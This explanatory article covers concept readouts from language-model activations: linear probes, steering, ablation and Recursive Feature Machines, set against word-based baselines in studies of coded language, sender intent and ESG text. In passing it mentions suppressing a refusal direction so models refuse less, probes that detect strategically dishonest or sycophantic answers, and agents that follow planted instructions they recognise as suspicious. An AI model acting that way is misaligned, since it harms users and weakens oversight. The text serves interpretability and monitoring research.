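# Reading concepts from a language model's activations to detect meaning that the words do not state

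## What it means to read a concept from inside a language model

Reading a concept from inside a language model means using its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, to infer whether an idea such as a threat or a planted instruction is present in the text. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Activations are of most interest when a text leaves its meaning unstated, because a detector that checks only the words then has little evidence to use.

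Suppose a shopkeeper receives the message "You have a lovely shop here. It would be a pity if anything happened to it." Most readers recognise a threat, and many would expect a demand for money to follow, even though the message contains no word for violence or payment. The message has a hidden meaning, which is content that a reader can infer from a text although no word in it states it.

A surface detector uses only the words or characters of a text. The simplest is a keyword list, and one containing "kill", "burn" and "pay" finds no match in the shop message. A regular expression, which is a pattern for strings of a fixed form such as card numbers, finds none either. A bag-of-words classifier learns from labelled examples how strongly each word counts for or against a label, but it ignores word order and context. It receives the shop message only as word counts, such as one "lovely", one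 "shop" and one "pity". A neighbour's note after a storm ("Lovely to see the shop open. A pity about the roof, but it could have happened to anyone") gives similar counts.

### What can be hidden

The sender of the shop message left the threat for the reader to infer. Linguists have studied implied meaning since the philosopher Paul Grice described how speakers leave content implicit and rely on hearers to supply it. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* gives the example "You don't look happy", which usually conveys that the person looks sad, although the words also fit a neutral mood. Implied meaning depends on the speaker's purpose, so an insurance agent could send the same shop message as a sales pitch.

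Writers can also disguise what they mean. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) classified coded language on social media by how writers conceal a meaning and readers recover it, rather than by topic or motive. Their taxonomy has 11 classes, divided into 33 mechanisms.

| Class | How the disguise works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Orthographic transformation | Alters characters but keeps the word legible | "w33d" for weed |
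| Phonetic substitution | Uses something that sounds alike | "not see" for Nazi |
| Formal compression | Shortens the expression | "DV" for domestic violence |
| Formal encoding systems | Applies a reversible rule | "1312" for ACAB, an anti-police slogan, by position in the alphabet |
| Conventional sign reassignment | Gives an ordinary word an agreed second meaning | "accountant" for sex worker |
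| Morpho-lexical encoding | Builds a new word from recognisable parts | "covidiot" |
| Referential alias encoding | Names someone by a known attribute | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos |
| Semantic circumlocution | Softens or talks around the subject | "passed away" for died |
| Metaphor and metonymy | Borrows the name of something similar or associated | "snow" for cocaine |
| Pictorial and symbolic encoding | Uses emoji as signs or as instructions | "deew" beside a left arrow, to be read backwards |
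| Cross-linguistic transformation | Switches language or script | "muerte" for death |

Some of these disguises are harder to catch with a keyword list than others. A moderator who learns of "w33d" can add it with little risk of flagging innocent posts, but adding "snow" or "accountant" would flag weather reports and tax advice. Writers also combine mechanisms. Of the 1,737 coded expressions that Firoozfar and colleagues collected, 257 used more than one. For example, "161" reduces Anti-Fascist Action to its initials and then turns the letters into numbers.

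A model can also represent something that it does not write. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download) whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, several of them answered these negated statements poorly, yet a simple classifier trained on the same models' activations separated true from false almost perfectly. The models represented the distinction but did not use it in their answers until post-training corrected this.

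### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, a long row of numbers. It then passes these vectors through several dozen layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms each position separately. Neither one replaces the vector. Both add their output to it, so that after layer ℓ the vector at a given position is

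h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum of everything that the attention modules and MLPs of layers 1 to ℓ have added.

This running vector is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the shared channel through which a model's components exchange information. The stream's value at one layer for one token is an activation. Each activation holds between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers in the models studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026).

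In models of this type, information flows only forwards. The activation at "lovely" cannot depend on "pity", which comes later, but the activation at the last word can draw on all the earlier words and their order. Many readouts therefore use the end of a text. Tsatsos, for instance, averaged the activations of the last eight tokens. A bag-of-words classifier counts words and ignores their order, so an activation might represent a threat that the classifier misses.

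Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. A readout for "financial institution" should therefore respond to "bank" in a text about loans but not in a text about a river. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for a direction in the space of activations, which is a weighted combination of all the numbers in the activation vector. Texts with the concept lie further along this direction than texts without it. Researchers call such a direction a concept vector. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. It works well for many concepts and fails for others, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation.

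### From an activation to a score

The standard tool for finding such a direction is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned offset, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the concept is present.

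In a small example, the activation has three numbers instead of four thousand, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and training on labelled threats and harmless messages has produced the weights w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and the offset b = −0.5. Multiplying h and w position by position and adding the results gives w·h = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.7. Adding the offset gives a score of 1.2, which the sigmoid turns into p = 0.77. A second message with the activation (−0.5, −1, 0.5) scores −1.8, so p = 0.14. Many changes to an activation don't affect the score. For example, adding (1, 0, 2) to the first activation leaves the score at 1.2 because the change is perpendicular to w. Tsatsos gives this as a likely reason why probes kept working on later versions of a model even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees.

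A probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred training examples can fit almost any labelling of those examples. Researchers therefore test it on texts it was not trained on, and they often repeat the process with shuffled labels. When Laubrock shuffled the labels, the probes did no better than chance.

A concept readout is any procedure that takes activations and returns a score, a word or a description for a concept. A linear probe is one kind of readout and belongs to the family of trained classifiers. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares several classifiers in this family, including attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, and probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. All of these classifiers need training examples,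 and each learns only the distinction that its examples illustrate.

Other readouts return word lists. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to a middle layer and shows which words score highest. The Jacobian lens ranks words by how strongly an activation promotes them in the model's output, on average over many contexts. Neither method needs labelled examples, but an analyst has to interpret the list.

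The most recent family of methods uses a verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, or answer questions about them, in sentences. Researchers can ask it questions that nobody had thought of in advance, but they must check whether its answers come from the activation or from a good guess.

A readout can detect a concept that the model does not use. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses a concept, researchers change the activation and watch the model's behaviour. One method, steering, replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the concept vector and α sets the strength. One well-known concept vector is the average activation on requests that a model refuses minus the average on requests it fulfils. Adding this vector makes the model refuse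 more, and suppressing it makes the model refuse less.

Ablation removes the direction instead:

h′ = h − ((h·w)/(w·w)) w.

For the three-number example, w·w = 1.96, and the formula turns (2, −1, 0.5) into roughly (0.96, −1.35, 1.02). The product with w is now zero, so the probe's output drops to sigmoid(−0.5) = 0.38, the same value it would give for any other text. If the model then behaves differently, it was using that direction. If its behavior doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

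### Comparing a readout with the text

Even an accurate probe may have learned only which words tend to occur in threats. Testing whether any concept readout adds to what a detector could learn from the text alone requires comparing the two on the same texts. The usual baseline is a bag-of-words model, often with TF-IDF weighting, which gives rare words more influence than common ones. Some versions also count pairs of neighbouring words or short runs of characters.

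The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two threats score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless messages score 0.6 and 0.1, the threat has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To use a detector in practice, someone also has to choose a threshold, and then the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, matters too. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 flags one of the two harmless messages, a false positive rate of one half.

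A probe's accuracy can look much less impressive when compared with that of a classifier that sees only the words. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes trained on several open-weight models to detect malicious requests were over 98% accurate on texts from the same datasets. A simple naive Bayes classifier, using only counts of words and short word sequences, reached 84% to 100% on the same material. Further tests showed that the probes had largely learned how malicious prompts are phrased. When a language model rewrote the prompts to remove the harm but keep the sentence pattern, for example by turning a request for making a bomb into one for making bread, the probes recognised only 8% to 37% of them as harmless. When the sentence pattern was changed too, they recognised 83% to 100%.

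Tsatsos obtained a better result with training data that prevents this shortcut. In the XSTest prompt set, safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words, so "How can I kill a Python process?" appears alongside a question about killing a person. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best classifier using only the text reached 0.73. On prompts from a different source, OR-Bench, the lead shrank, with the probes reaching 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench, which a single AUROC figure does not reveal. These probes seem to detect something beyond vocabulary, but how much depends heavily on the test. Researchers can control for vocabulary more strictly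 with matched pairs, which are two texts written to share wording but differ in the meaning being tested.

A model's answers can also lack information that is plain in the words of a text. Laubrock asked the same models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. The probes reached a median AUROC of about 0.83. When asked directly, the post-trained version of Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models, scored about 0.28, which means that it tended to rank the messages the wrong way round. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.89, so the information could be found without the model's activations.

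Word counts are a weak baseline for detecting disguised or implied meaning. A stronger one is another language model that reads the text. On the 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts that Firoozfar and colleagues annotated, 45% of which contained coded language, classifiers using words or character sequences were right 68% of the time. GPT-5.4 reached 79% with a plain prompt and 84% when the prompt included the taxonomy. A readout with 75% accuracy on these posts would therefore be more accurate than the word-based classifiers but less accurate than a model that reads the post.

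How well a model can detect unstated meaning by reading the text depends on what it knows. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the in-group language of two extremist forums. Llama 3.3 took "roping", which means suicide on the misogynist forum Incels, to mean forming romantic relationships. For that forum's vocabulary, 45% of Llama 3.3's definitions were correct when it received no context and 90% when it received ten example posts. Newer models may need less help. But a probe gets background knowledge from its labelled examples, so a model that reads the text should get comparable background in its prompt when the two are compared.

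Such demanding comparisons have given mixed results so far. According to the review of earlier work in *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes detected strategically dishonest answers at least as well as monitors without access to activations, but access to a model's internals did not measurably help an AI agent that audits other models. A probe that only matches a monitor can still be preferable because it takes less computation. It needs one multiplication on numbers that the model has already computed, whereas a second language model has to process the whole text again.

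## The same message sent with two different intents

Matched pairs allow a fairer comparison between a probe and a surface detector. A July 2026 study built such pairs around messages in which someone tells a language model about something they have made, such as a birdhouse. The sender may want recognition, in which case a warm reply is enough, or an evaluation, in which case criticism is welcome.

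Both versions of the birdhouse message end with the same words: "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An earlier clause sets the intent, with the sender either just sharing the news or asking the reader to be blunt. The probe uses the activation at the last token. That token has the same starting vector in both versions, so the two activations can differ only if attention modules have carried something over from the earlier clause.

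### Keeping the probe from learning the wording

Test sets that are not matched in this way can be very easy to sort by wording. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) reports that a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a standard set for testing whether a model's activations distinguish an evaluation from real use. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a probe trained on such material classified 94.5% of ordinary prompts as evaluations when they were rewritten in the format of a benchmark, for example as multiple-choice questions. Training the probe on pairs in which format and context varied independently reduced this error to 7.2%.

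The birdhouse study uses 60 objects, each in a recognition version and an evaluation version, for 120 messages in total. The opening clause has eight phrasings for each intent. If the same phrasings appeared in training and testing, a probe could succeed by learning that "blunt" goes with evaluation. To test the probe only on clauses absent from its training data, the study pairs each recognition phrasing with an evaluation phrasing, trains the probe on seven pairs, and tests it on the eighth, repeating this until every pair has been tested.

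Since each round leaves the linear probe only about 105 training messages, the author first compressed every activation to at most 40 numbers, keeping the combinations that vary most between messages. To measure how well this procedure scores by chance, the author shuffled the labels ten times and repeated it each time. A plain shuffle gives different labels to messages that open with the same clause, so it can reveal overfitting but not whether the probe has memorised phrasings. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a stricter control, which assigns one random label to every occurrence of a word. The equivalent here would give all messages with the same opening clause the same random label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such random tasks hardly resemble language and that a probe that only memorises does best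 on them. In the birdhouse study, testing on unseen phrasings already mostly guards against memorisation, because memorising one clause doesn't help with a new one.

The bag-of-words baseline read the whole message, including the earlier clause, and was tested on the same unseen phrasings. Its accuracy was 0.48, about chance. A weight learned for "blunt" doesn't help it classify a message that asks for flaws instead. The probe on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model with 36 layers, scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. The probe reached 1.00 at its best layer on all six models in the main test, which came from four families. Probes could also read the intent before post-training.

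The probe's score rises with depth, which suggests that it reads a meaning the model has computed. Early activations still carry much information about which words the text contains. To treat two differently worded clauses as the same kind of request, a model has to combine their words, and that takes several layers. The author checked this reasoning with a deliberately leaky version of the test, which gave the two intents distinctive wording and used the same phrasings in training and testing. The probe scored 1.00 at every layer of this version, even layer 6, because it only had to recognise clauses from its training data. Information about the wording had therefore reached the place where the probe reads by layer 6, so the late arrival of that information is unlikely to be the only reason for the later rise in the main test.

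The layer at which the curve rises differs between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had already reached 0.99 by layer 10 of 32. A rising curve also doesn't show which meaning the model has computed, because senders who want an evaluation differ from those who want recognition in other ways too.

### Ruling out easier explanations

One such difference is that only the evaluation messages made a request, so the probe might have learned to detect requests of any kind. To test this, the author rewrote the recognition clauses as requests too, such as "please just celebrate this with me". The probe still reached 0.96 to 1.00 on four models, compared with 0.69 for a bag-of-words classifier, which could now use the difference in vocabulary between celebration and criticism.

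A more serious limitation of both tests is that the earlier clause states what the sender wants, so the meaning is not hidden. In a harder version, the sender never states the wish, and the reader has to infer it from the circumstances. Bag-of-words rose to 0.65 on this version, so the descriptions of the circumstances included some telltale words. The probe on Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model added for a few of the tests, scored 0.93, down from 0.99 when the clause stated the intent.

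Warmth is another possible shortcut, because people who want recognition tend to write more warmly. When the author separated warmth from intent, the probe could still distinguish the two intents, but it transferred less well than in the main test. The probe therefore probably relies partly on tone in ordinary messages.

The author also tried two other pairs of intents.

| What the sender wants | Bag-of-words accuracy | Probe accuracy |
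|---|---|---|
| Recognition or evaluation, set by a clause | 0.46–0.48 | 1.00 on six models |
| The same, with an explicit request in both | 0.69 | 0.96–1.00 on four models |
| The same, never stated | 0.65 | 0.93 on Qwen2.5-32B |
| To vent about a problem or to solve it, stated | 0.79 | 0.97–1.00 on two models |
| Support with a difficulty or help with it, never stated | 0.57 | 0.71–0.86 on six models |

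The contrast between support and help is the study's best evidence for reading an unstated intent. The wording of these messages gives few clues to the intent, and the probe beats the word counter on every model. However, the smallest margins are modest, and the test has only 40 messages for each intent. The whole design is also limited by how closely the wording can be matched. A sender can hardly ask to vent without using words about venting, so the author could not match those pairs closely. Harmful and legitimate requests about the same subject are similarly hard to match, because stating a purpose usually requires words specific to it.

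### Representing an intent and acting on it

A model can represent what a sender wants and still reply as if it did not. The author generated replies to the 60 recognition messages and counted how many acknowledged the object without offering feedback. Qwen2.5-3B did this in 65% of its replies, Qwen2.5-7B in 60% and Llama-3.1-8B in 57%. The other three models in the main test did so in 82% to 93%. The probe scored 1.00 on all six models, so its accuracy does not predict which ones will act on the intent.

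To test whether the represented intent can influence the reply, the author added the probe's weight vector, fitted at a late layer, to the model's activations at the last position while it wrote its answer. This steering raised the share of Qwen2.5-3B's replies that respected the wish for recognition from 0.65 to 0.82 at half strength and to 0.98 at full strength, where the added vector was as long as a typical activation. Stronger steering made the text incoherent. Stating the sender's intent plainly in the prompt raised the share to 0.93, so steering was not clearly better than telling the model. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 0.45.

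Steering worked at later layers than probing. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B the probe was perfect, but adding the direction there left the share at 0.67. Adding it at layer 28 raised the share to 1.00. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order, with a smaller gap. The author interprets this as the model representing the intent first and only later using it to shape the reply. But many features that models act on may show the same delay, and the study does not include one for comparison.

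The evidence from steering is also weaker than the jump to 0.98 suggests. As a control, the author steered with 48 random directions of the same length. With the intent direction, the number of Qwen2.5-3B's replies that contained feedback differed by 14 out of 24 between steering towards evaluation and steering towards recognition. The largest difference from a random direction was 13. Steering with the intent direction also suppressed feedback that senders had asked for. On the two smaller Qwen models, the share of evaluation messages that received feedback fell from 0.77 to 0.07 and from 0.80 to 0.12. For the contrast between support and help, random directions worked as well as the learned one, so the author claims only that the model represents the intent in that case.

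Even the size of the original gap depends on the scoring method. The main measure looks for phrases that offer feedback, so it too relies on surface wording. A second measure, which compared each reply's overall meaning with sample replies, put Qwen2.5-7B's unsteered share at 0.90 instead of 0.60. The author argues that the second measure mis-scored warm replies that went on to give tips. This is plausible, since "That's fantastic!" followed by a list of improvements does not give the sender what they wanted.

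In other cases too, a model may not act on information that a probe can read from it. Laubrock trained models on 2,000 additional, correctly labelled judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news text. This changed the models' answers but left the probes on the text almost unchanged. The answers improved on newspaper and textbook material but got worse on chat messages. A more dangerous example is AI agents that identify a planted instruction as suspicious but follow it anyway.

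In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared probes with the models' own explicit classifications of user requests. The three questions were whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes answered all three correctly for 94% of requests, and the model itself, prompted with four examples, did so for 68%. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, and Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might narrow the gap.

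### Would reading the whole message do as well?

The probe beat a word counter, but the birdhouse message still contains the clause that sets the intent. A person can read "be blunt" and recognize the intent without seeing the activations. A sentence-embedding classifier might also recognize it from the text. This method uses a separate model to turn each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together, and trains a simple classifier on those vectors. A language model could also read the message and answer a question about it. The birdhouse study tested neither method as a baseline. It used sentence embeddings to score replies, but not to classify the messages.

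On the version with a stated intent, a capable language model would almost certainly score near 1.00 as well. The result therefore shows that these models represent the intent in a simple form before they reply, but not that activations reveal something a reader would miss. The missing baseline matters most for the versions with an unstated intent, because bag-of-words is weakest when a reader has to combine clues.

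Choo and colleagues did run the stronger comparison on their own task. They trained a classifier on embeddings from E5, a text-embedding model, using the same 1,600 requests as the probes. They also trained classifiers based on words and short character sequences. On the main test, the probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, compared with 83% to 86% for the text classifiers. The lead grew when the wording was misleading. For example, one request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests a live inventory check, but the request already contains the answer. Across 220 requests of this kind, the probes scored 58% to 62% and the text classifiers 36% to 39%.

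So a probe can beat a sentence embedding, at least one from a fairly small and old model. But the labels in that study deliberately follow the verb in the request. "Find a hotel" counts as a search even if the user obviously means to book, so the test gives little evidence about whether probes can detect unstated wishes.

The advantage of probes over methods that read only the text can also disappear. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next: a change within a character, between characters or in the world around them. The probes did better than the base rates for at least four events ahead, but they beat a modern embedding model given the same stretch of story only for the next event. Comparing the probes only with the base rates would have wrongly suggested that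 the activations revealed more than the text about the three events after that.

Classifiers based on word counts sometimes perform nearly as well as probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that a classifier using weighted word counts from a model's replies came within 0.01 to 0.08 AUROC of probes trained to detect sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

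*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes two baselines that would suit the birdhouse messages. One retrains an entire language model as a classifier on the same examples as the probe. The other checks which of two statements about the message an unmodified language model rates as the more likely continuation. For a fair test, the unmodified model's prompt should also include the seven training pairs of phrasings when it is tested on the eighth.

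### What eight phrasings can support

The birdhouse set uses sixty objects, but changing a birdhouse to a bookshelf doesn't change the clause that carries the intent, so the test has eight independent cases rather than 120. Eight successes are still unlikely to be luck. If a probe with no information about intent got each pair of phrasings entirely right or entirely wrong at random, it would get all eight right once in 256 attempts. It is less clear whether those eight pairs, all written by one author, represent the ways people ask for praise or criticism.

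Noël measured how much such choices can matter by building concept vectors for "this is an evaluation" from 36 combinations of framings, with identical task texts in each. Two vectors built from the same framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two built from different framings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. More tasks therefore could not make up for too few framings. Noël connects this to psychologist Herbert Clark's old warning that researchers often test a handful of words or sentences and then generalise as if they had tested the whole language.

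The birdhouse study gives stronger evidence than a study with a single prompt, because its probe had to work on phrasings it had not seen. The probe also correctly classified all 23 messages written without templates, such as one about finishing a first 5k run. But the author wrote those messages too, and knew which intent each was meant to convey.

Natural messages are difficult in a different way, because someone has to decide what the sender wanted. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) studied personal advice questions, posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and several other collections. It trained probes to predict how strongly a user was seeking validation, emotional support or information, among other things. The probes reached average AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.85, and steering with them reduced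 the models' flattery of users. The labels, however, came from language models that had read the same messages. The probes therefore learned to reproduce those models' judgments, and the test cannot show whether they would detect intent better than the models did. The judgments were also imperfect, since even the best labeling models had an AUROC of about 0.72 against human annotators.

The right answer can even depend on who receives the message. Cheng and colleagues wrote questions that implicitly ask for reassurance and asked crowdworkers what kind of response the asker wanted. 94% chose reassurance or emotional support when they thought of the question as addressed to another person, compared with 58% when they imagined putting the same question to an AI system.

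## Measuring how much of a business text concerns a given subject

People agree more often on what a sentence is about than on what its sender wants, so a readout for a subject can be trained on more reliable labels. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) tests such readouts on sentences from company reports and news articles. It covers the three subjects that investors call ESG: environmental matters, social matters such as the treatment of staff, and governance, which is how a company makes decisions and who holds it to account. Three experts labelled 2,000 sentences for each subject, and all three agreed on 87% to 92% of them.

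Most of these sentences state their subject openly, so the results are more relevant to measuring a subject than to detecting an unstated one. Single words are still an unreliable guide, because "green" can describe a traffic light and a sentence about an audit committee may not contain the word "governance".

The authors used four open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, without retraining them. They put each sentence into a prompt with a question about the subject, such as whether the text discusses board structures, ethics codes or regulatory compliance. The activations therefore reflect the question as well as the sentence.

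### Two ways to find a direction

The first method trains a linear probe on every layer except the earliest, which gives between 31 and 59 scores per sentence. A second classifier learns how much weight to give each layer's score. To train this classifier only on scores for sentences that the probes were not trained on, the authors split the training data into five parts and use probes trained on four parts to score the fifth.

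The second method, the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), allows for a curved relation between activations and labels. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, describe two steps that the algorithm repeats. In the first, kernel ridge regression predicts the label of a new activation from its similarity to the training activations. The similarity of two activations x and z is

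K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L),

where L sets how slowly similarity falls with distance, and M is a square matrix that determines how much each kind of difference counts. At the start, M counts all differences equally.

The second step finds out which differences mattered. For each training activation, the algorithm computes the gradient g, a list of how fast the prediction changes as each number in the activation changes. Multiplying g by its own transpose gives a matrix, and averaging these matrices over the n training activations gives the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

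M = (1/n) Σ g gᵀ.

This matrix replaces the old M. In the next round, two activations count as dissimilar mainly if they differ in ways that affect the prediction.

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that the gradients at two training activations are (2, 1) and (2, −1). The first outer product has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and the second has the rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1). Their average, the AGOP, has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The eigenvectors of a matrix are the directions that it stretches without turning. Here they are (1, 0), with a stretch of 4, and (0, 1), with a stretch of 1. The prediction is most sensitive to the first direction, so (1, 0) becomes the first concept vector. Increasing the second number raises the prediction at the first activation and lowers it at the second. The AGOP keeps this information as a weaker second vector, whereas averaging the gradients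 would give (2, 0) and lose it.

An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so Hazenoot and colleagues flipped any vector that pointed away from the labelled subject. They kept the top five vectors at each layer and scored each sentence by the cosine similarity between its activations and these vectors, averaged over all layers.

They expected RFM to perform best. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes a later study in which the same group had used it to find 512 concepts, from a fear of marriage to the persona of a conspiracy theorist. But its lead over simpler methods was sometimes small. On HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, Beaglehole and colleagues reported 93.8% accuracy for RFM, 93.5% for logistic regression and 92.9% for linear regression, with each method combining all layers.

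### How much the activations add

The ranges in this table cover the four models. All columns give accuracy except the last.

| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance | Governance AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 0.671 | 0.598 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| Share of words on a 16-term list | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| Topic model with 25 topics | 0.777 | 0.731 | 0.769 | 0.780 |
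| TF-IDF on words and word pairs | 0.883 | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.894 |
| Classifier on text embeddings | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.836 | 0.918 |
| The model's own yes-or-no answer | 0.864–0.930 | 0.804–0.836 | 0.756–0.842 | 0.830–0.861 |
| First RFM vector | 0.892–0.936 | 0.818–0.868 | 0.770–0.846 | 0.811–0.877 |
| Average of five RFM vectors | 0.844–0.940 | 0.768–0.834 | 0.802–0.840 | 0.847–0.881 |
| Linear probe | 0.943–0.951 | 0.915–0.922 | 0.859–0.863 | 0.909–0.913 |
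| Best fine-tuned classifier | 0.957 | 0.934 | 0.897 | not reported |

The linear probe clearly beats the word list, which found only 7% of the governance sentences. The probe beats TF-IDF by 6.8 percentage points on environmental sentences and 5.7 on social ones, but by only 0.8 on governance ones, even with the best choice of model and settings.

The probe has no clear advantage over the embedding classifier. Its accuracy is 0.8 points higher on environmental sentences, 0.3 points lower on social ones and 2.8 points higher on governance ones. On governance, however, the embedding classifier has the higher AUROC, so it ranks the sentences at least as well. The embedding classifier's training gave extra weight to the rarer positive examples, which made it flag too many sentences and probably explains most of its lower accuracy. Its embedding model has 8 billion parameters and is much stronger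 than the one that Choo and colleagues' probes outperformed on user requests.

The fine-tuned classifiers, small language models that other researchers had retrained for each subject, still outperform the best probes by 0.6, 1.2 and 3.3 points. The probe has the advantage of needing few labels and no retraining of a language model. With 100 labels, it matched or beat the model's own answer in eight of the twelve combinations of model and subject, and with 250 labels it did so in eleven.

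With 1,000 labels, the probe beat the models' own answers in all twelve comparisons, by 6.1 points on average on the same test sentences. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information missing from the models' answers. But as in Choo and colleagues' study, the probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples. Some of the gap may come from learning where these annotators drew the line between yes and no. On environmental sentences, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's own answers were 7.4 points less accurate than the probe, but the AUROCs differed by only 0.014. The model ranked the sentences almost as well as the probe and mainly put the boundary in the wrong place. On social sentences, the gap in AUROC reached 0.095 for one model, so a misplaced boundary can't explain the whole gap.

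The probe also beat the first RFM vector in all twelve combinations, by 4.3 points on average. This gap may be due less to the directions themselves than to how the study combined them across layers. The probe's second classifier learned how much weight to give each layer, while the RFM score weighted all layers equally. Beaglehole and colleagues, by contrast, had trained a classifier to combine the layers for RFM. RFM was also more sensitive to the prompt. On governance, accuracy varied across seven prompts by 8 to 9 points for the first vector and by 3 to 5 points for a probe on the last token.

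No method can do much better than its labels. One of the RFM's most confident errors on governance was on a sentence about directors' legal duty to disclose conflicts of interest, which the annotators had marked as not about governance.

### From token scores to a document score

Measuring a whole document requires combining the activations of its tokens, which is called pooling. The simplest method uses only the last token. Mean pooling averages over all tokens, and max pooling takes the highest value. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention probes, which use attention pooling, an average with learned weights.

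For a linear score, averaging the activations first gives the same result as averaging the token scores:

w·((h₁ + … + hₙ)/n) + b = the average of (w·hᵢ + b).

Hazenoot and colleagues took the maximum of each number in the activation separately across tokens, which can produce a vector that no single token had. This differs from taking the highest token score, which comes from one token.

A ten-token passage about quarterly sales might mention a director's dismissal for bribery. Suppose a governance probe gives the token "bribery" a score of 4 and the other nine tokens a score of −1. The mean is (−9 + 4)/10 = −0.5, and the maximum is 4. In a second passage, which is only about sales, every token scores −0.4, so the mean and the maximum are both −0.4. With a threshold of 0, the first passage is detected by its maximum but not by its mean, which is lower than the mean of the second passage.

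*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that real activations often look like the first passage. Most tokens inside a stretch of text that expresses joy, for example, score no higher on a "joy" vector than tokens elsewhere. Only a few, called SuperActivators, score clearly higher. Detection usually worked best with a threshold that only 5% to 10% of the tokens inside such stretches exceeded. Lower thresholds let in too many unrelated tokens.

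On three text collections, using the highest-scoring token gave F1 scores of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45. F1 combines the share of positives found with the share of flags that are correct. Averaging over tokens gave 0.51, 0.52 and 0.28, and using only the last token gave 0.42, 0.45 and 0.21. Asking the model directly gave 0.29, 0.51 and 0.25.

Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention. Some attention modules contain parts, called heads, that both look for a concept and write it back into the residual stream. In a simplified version, such a head changes the score s of token i to

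sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where λ is the strength of the head and the attention weights αᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ), with γ setting how sharply the head focuses. A token with a high score therefore attends mostly to other high-scoring tokens and gains more. Take one token at 2, one at 1 and eight at 0, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. After one step, the scores are about 2.97, 1.57 and 0.30. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.39, and the gap below them from 1 to 1.27. The theory does not explain where the first differences come from.

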